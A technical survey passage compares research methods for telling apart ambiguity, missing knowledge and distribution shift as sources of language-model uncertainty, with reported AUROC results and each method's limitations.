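A language model has to interpret an ambiguous question to rewrite it, and the new version may keep only one of the meanings. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore change the question in ways that don't depend on its meaning. Fixed rules replace a word with a synonym, turn "who's" into "who is", or put "Hey so" in front of the question. A variant uses the model's internal signals to choose which words to change. The researchers pool five answers to the original question with one answer to each changed version, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of ambiguity.

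They tested their argument on AQuA, a set of questions about pictures. When a language model paraphrased the questions instead, the AUROC for detecting ambiguity fell from 0.71 to 0.64, the same as for repeated sampling on the unchanged questions, so paraphrasing added nothing. The objection has less force against clarification ensembling, which deliberately writes several readings of a question and fails only if it misses the ones that matter. The main comparison did not include that method.

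The better of the two variants had an average AUROC of 0.63 to 0.64 over four datasets for each of three model families, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the best competing method. A system that relied on these scores would still make many mistakes. With Gemma 3 27B on AQuA, the rule-based variant flagged 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones.

Interpreting the score as ambiguity assumes that small changes in wording change the answers only when a question has several readings, but the errors show that this is not always true. Of the 46 false alarms, 22 were counting questions, where the model probably had trouble seeing the objects rather than understanding the question. Most of the missed questions were unclear about which object a word referred to, and the model often picked one object and kept to it.

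In another experiment, Chen and colleagues showed Qwen3 4B its own conflicting answers and asked it to decide on one. On AmbigQA, accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on ambiguous questions and by 18 on clear ones. If the conflicts came only from ambiguity, clear questions should not have benefited as much. This too suggests that the score measures answer instability in general, which missing knowledge can also cause.

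### Readings the model can answer

A model can compare two readings of a question only if it can find and answer both. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) call the number of valid answers to a question its world ambiguity, and the number that a given model can produce its model ambiguity. In their example, "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two valid answers: Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that can produce only the second answer has a model ambiguity of 1, although the question is just as ambiguous.

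Their method, CircleClar, estimates model ambiguity in three steps. First, the model lists every plausible answer it can, several times. For each answer, it then writes a clarified question to which that answer would be correct. Finally, it answers each clarified question several times without being shown the proposed answer. CircleClar keeps a proposed answer only if the model gives it more often than any other and its frequency meets a chosen threshold. For example, Sterling Holloway stays on the list if his name meets both conditions among the model's answers to "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?"

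The system abstains if the list is empty, answers if it has one entry, and asks the user if it has two or more. This comes close to defining each source by the action that remedies it.

CircleClar recovered the model's set of valid answers best in 7 of the 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. It was also the strongest method overall at detecting model ambiguity, while most earlier ambiguity scores were close to chance on this task. The comparison somewhat favors CircleClar because Tang and colleagues used a very similar test to decide which answers a model "knows": they gave it the dataset's clarified questions and checked whether it reliably produced the listed answers.

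The method assumes that the model knows any answer it gives consistently. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that consistently believes a false answer also passes this test. The rule for choosing an action can also fail, because the list leaves out answers the model doesn't know. If the model knows only the 2016 film, the list has one entry and the system answers "Scarlett Johansson", which is wrong for a user who means the older film. The model may also know that there are two films but not know the older one's cast, and then it should ask which film the user means and search. If the bank's assistant knows none of the card fees, the list is empty and the rule would make it abstain, when it should ask which card the customer means and then search.

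### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

A method can also keep the question fixed and consult another model. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model in place of the unknown true probabilities. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may be uncertain after both, but a larger one should be confident after the first and uncertain after the second.

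The researchers ran a small and a large model on Wikipedia articles written after the models were trained. They selected tokens about which the small model was similarly uncertain. They labelled this uncertainty as missing knowledge if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and as aleatoric if the large model was about as uncertain as the small one. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the small model's internal state, so that they would not need the large model once the probe was trained.

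They also tested the probes on other kinds of text, without further training.

| Test text | AUROC, LLaMA 7B (labels from 30B) | AUROC, Pythia 1.4B (labels from 12B) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Code | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.76 |

A threshold on the small model's entropy reached only 0.54 and 0.59 on Wikipedia, so the model's internal state contains information that the spread of its predictions does not. Much of that information remained useful on unfamiliar text, although it was less useful for Pythia on code. These results come from an easier version of the task, which left out tokens where the large model was moderately uncertain. Including those tokens reduced accuracy from the high 80s to about 75% for LLaMA 7B with labels from the 65-billion-parameter model.

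The labels depend on the assumption that the large model has learned whatever can be learned. If neither model has learned when Johns commissioned the splash piece, both will be uncertain about the year, and the method will give the date the same label as the open-ended continuation of "Vänern is". The method also works on single tokens and does not separate ambiguity from output variability, because in both cases the large model spreads its probability over several continuations.

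Ahdritz and colleagues tried a method that needs neither labels nor a larger model. They put one of the model's own suggested continuations into the prompt and checked whether the model then copied it. They expected a model to copy the continuation if it lacked the relevant fact, but not if it had learned that several continuations are possible. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, but only 0.53 to 0.54 for Pythia models.

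### Disagreement between similar models

Several models of about the same size can reveal a mistake that one of them repeats. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies. Let $s_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity between two answers from the model under test, and $s_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between one of its answers and one from another model. They define

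$$\underbrace{1-s_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{1-s_{\text{self}}}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{s_{\text{self}}-s_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The table below applies the formula to the splash piece, counting similarity as 1 if the years are the same and 0 if they differ. The correct year is 1969.

| Model's answers | Other models' answers | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
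|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1961 | Always 1969 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half 1961, half 1969 | Always 1969 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always 1961 | Always 1961 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method was designed for the case in the top row, where the model repeats a mistake that the other models do not make. In the second row, the model lacks knowledge that the others have, yet the epistemic term is 0 because the model's own variation accounts for the whole difference. The term therefore measures missing knowledge mainly when the model is consistent. In the last row, all the models make the same mistake and the method finds no uncertainty. Hamidieh and colleagues note that this can happen when the models have similar training data.

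On every dataset tested, the total uncertainty score detected errors better on average than the model's own variation did, with the same number of samples. AUROC increased by 0.15 on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than right ones, so the comparison finds some confident mistakes.

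These gains don't show that the decomposition is correct. The self-similarity cancels out of the total, which depends only on how well the model agrees with the others. On seven of ten datasets, the epistemic term alone was worse than the model's own variation for deciding which answers to withhold. The study also evaluated the scores by how well they predicted errors, not by whether a high epistemic score meant the model lacked a fact.

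As in other ensembles, the models can also disagree because a question has several valid answers. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the epistemic term worked best on tasks where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly, such as translation, and poorly on summarization, where many different summaries are acceptable.

### Two labels for each case

The methods described so far use language models to infer what is true. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) instead uses several independent labels for each case. In its example, a model predicts from X-ray scans a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Either every such scan is borderline, or half of them clearly call for a cast, the other half clearly don't, and the model can't tell which are which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the labels are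 "cast" in both situations, so the labels can't distinguish them. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree about half the time if the scans are borderline and agree if the scans are clear.

| What is true of the scans | Both doctors say "cast" | The doctors differ | Both say "no cast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are borderline | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half need a cast, half do not | 50% | 0% | 50% |

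If $p$ is the true probability of the label "cast" for a given scan and $m$ is the average of $p$ over all scans with the same prediction, then

$$\underbrace{m(1-m)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{within scans}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p)}_{\text{between scans}}.$$

With one label per scan, we can estimate only $m$, and so only the total. Two independent labels for the same scan differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the part within scans is half the overall rate of disagreement. If $m$ is 50% and the doctors differ on 30% of scans, the total of 0.25 consists of 0.15 within scans and 0.10 between them, and a better model could remove only the 0.10.

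Higher-order calibration extends ordinary calibration to predictions that are mixtures of probabilities. Instead of "50%", the model might predict that "half of these cases have a probability of 100% and half have 0%". It is higher-order calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same prediction, the true probabilities are distributed as predicted. Ahdritz and colleagues prove, without assumptions about the form of the data, that the aleatoric uncertainty the model reports is then correct on average over those cases. Two labels per case are enough for the measure of variance used above, but estimating entropy accurately takes more.

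The same reasoning could apply to questions for a language model. If two people independently type "What is the capital of Georgia?" and one says they meant the country while the other says they meant the state, the question is ambiguous. Two careful annotators who look up the date of the splash piece should agree, so a model's uncertainty about it must come from missing knowledge. Two samples from the model cannot replace these labels, because they come from the model's distribution instead of the true one.

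The main difficulty is collecting enough labels. For yes-or-no labels, the paper's bound requires about 1,000 cases labelled twice per group of predictions to estimate the distribution of label pairs within an error of 0.1 with 95% probability. With ten possible labels, it requires about 8,200. Some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, cannot be observed twice. The guarantee applies to the average over a group, not to an individual case. It also requires the two labels to be independent, which they are not if both annotators copy the same mistaken web page. After a distribution shift, labels from the old source no longer support the guarantee, just as with conformal prediction.

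### Questions with known probabilities

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial worlds in which the true probabilities are known, so they don't have to be estimated. Each world has hidden factors with chosen probabilities and a fixed rule that determines the outcome. The model reads a memo that mentions only some of the factors, then estimates the probability of an outcome, such as whether a company will default or a journal will accept a paper. The model learns how the world works from other memos whose outcomes are given.

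In a simple case of the same kind, a company defaults if at least two of three independent risks are present, and each risk has a probability of 50%. If the memo shows that one risk is present and leaves out the other two, the probability of default is exactly 75%, the chance that at least one of the other two is present, and no model could make a better prediction from that memo.

Knowing the exact probability of an outcome, rather than just observing the outcome once, makes it possible to separate the model's error from the uncertainty in the task. Given one of the benchmark's memos about a submitted paper, the probability of acceptance is 86%. If a model predicts 60%, its expected log loss is 0.57 nats. Of this, 0.41 is unavoidable with the information in the memo, and the remaining 0.16, the KL divergence, is the model's error.

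Among sixteen models that each received 25 labelled memos, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence on the peer review memos, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two sets. Faults in the measures also show up when the true probabilities are known. One calibration measure, which looks for errors in subgroups, reported an error even for the true probabilities, because it counts chance variation in the labels as miscalibration. In another test, agents that looked up the recorded outcomes scored 100% accuracy on them, but their accuracy against the true probabilities was below the best achievable.

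Dai and colleagues provide a strict test for methods that separate missing knowledge from unavoidable uncertainty. In their test, the unavoidable uncertainty arises because a memo about a clear yes-or-no question leaves out information. This differs from ambiguity in a question that the user could clarify. Results from artificial worlds also may not apply to facts that a model learned from the web.

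### Diagnosis by a second model

Written answers often include reasons, which their probabilities leave out. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* uses these reasons to diagnose the source of a model's uncertainty. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen. Several answers mentioned that Meighen took over from Borden in July. The model evidently had the facts, and its answers differed because "in 1920" could refer to either part of the year.

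The procedure draws ten answers and continues only if they vary enough. A second model, OpenAI's o1-mini in most of the experiments, then receives the question and the answers and attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. If knowledge is missing, it also identifies the missing fact. In one example, a model's answers differed on whether a flashlight converts electrical or chemical energy first. According to the second model, some of the answers didn't account for the chemical energy stored in a battery.

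This is consistent with the proof that answers alone cannot identify the source, because the second model also uses the explanations and its own knowledge of the subject. The method assumes that both are reliable. If the second model lacks the relevant fact, it may mistake a false answer for one that reflects another valid reading of the question.

To check the diagnoses, the researchers clarified the questions and measured the variation again. It fell sharply for questions the second model had classified as ambiguous and changed little for those where it had diagnosed missing knowledge. This is better evidence than a comparison with human labels alone, because it tests whether the suggested remedy works. However, a clarified question can give away part of the answer, which would reduce variation even if the model answering it had lacked the fact.

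The initial filter is a more serious limitation, because the second model never examines cases where the first model keeps to one reading of an ambiguous question or repeats the same wrong answer.

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) also divides uncertainty into three parts, but its parts are ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in decoding. The third part, like the decoding stage in Ou and colleagues' scheme, matters more to an engineer than to a user. Neither this division nor the second model's labels treat distribution shift as a separate source.

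### How the methods cover the three sources

The table shows what the main experiments tested. It also includes ProbabilityBench, which is a benchmark rather than a method, because it could be used to test the methods.

| Method | Added information | Ambiguity | Missing knowledge | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification ensembling | Clarified questions | Tested | Estimated, not tested separately | Not tested |
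| Spectral uncertainty | Clarified questions, similarity of answers | Tested | Estimated, not tested separately | Not tested |
| Small changes in wording | Answers to changed questions | Tested | Not separated from ambiguity | Not tested |
| CircleClar | Answers recovered from clarified questions | Tested, relative to the model | Tested as the choice to abstain | Not tested |
| Larger model as stand-in | The larger model's confidence | Combined with output variability | Tested | Probe tested on other kinds of text |
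| Cross-model disagreement | Other models' answers | Not separated | Tested only through errors | Not tested |
| Higher-order calibration | Two or more labels per case | Part of the variation within cases | Variation between cases | Not covered by the guarantee |
| ProbabilityBench | Exact probabilities | Not included | Measured as distance from the truth | Not tested |
| Diagnosis by a second model | Explanations and outside knowledge | Tested | Tested | Not tested |

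Only the larger-model method has a result for distribution shift. Its probes still work fairly well on unfamiliar text, but they do not detect that the text is unfamiliar. No method in the table was tested on all three sources.

The euro question illustrates this gap. Suppose a model whose data end in 2023 always answers that 20 countries use the euro. The answer stays at 20 when the question is clarified to mean the present, and CircleClar keeps it as the only entry on its list. A larger model with equally old data is confident of the same number, as are other models of the same age. Two annotators who labelled the question in 2025 both wrote 20. The second model doesn't examine the answers because they all agree. Every method reports little or no uncertainty, although the answer has been wrong since Bulgaria adopted the euro.

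Measures of unfamiliar input would also miss this case, but running them alongside these methods might help with questions in Scots or on subjects missing from the data used to fit the confidence estimates.

Testing a method on all three sources would require questions that differ in one respect at a time. Each question could be clear or ambiguous, about a fact the model has or has not learned, and on a subject inside or outside the data used to fit the method, which makes eight combinations. The matched questions in *Why Don't You Know?* already vary ambiguity this way. For the bank's assistant, developers could write clear and ambiguous questions about both cards and poets, and check separately which answers the model has learned. A method that separates the sources should change its ambiguity score when only the wording becomes unclear, and its knowledge score when only the fact is missing.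 It should also flag both scores as untested when the subject changes from cards to poets.
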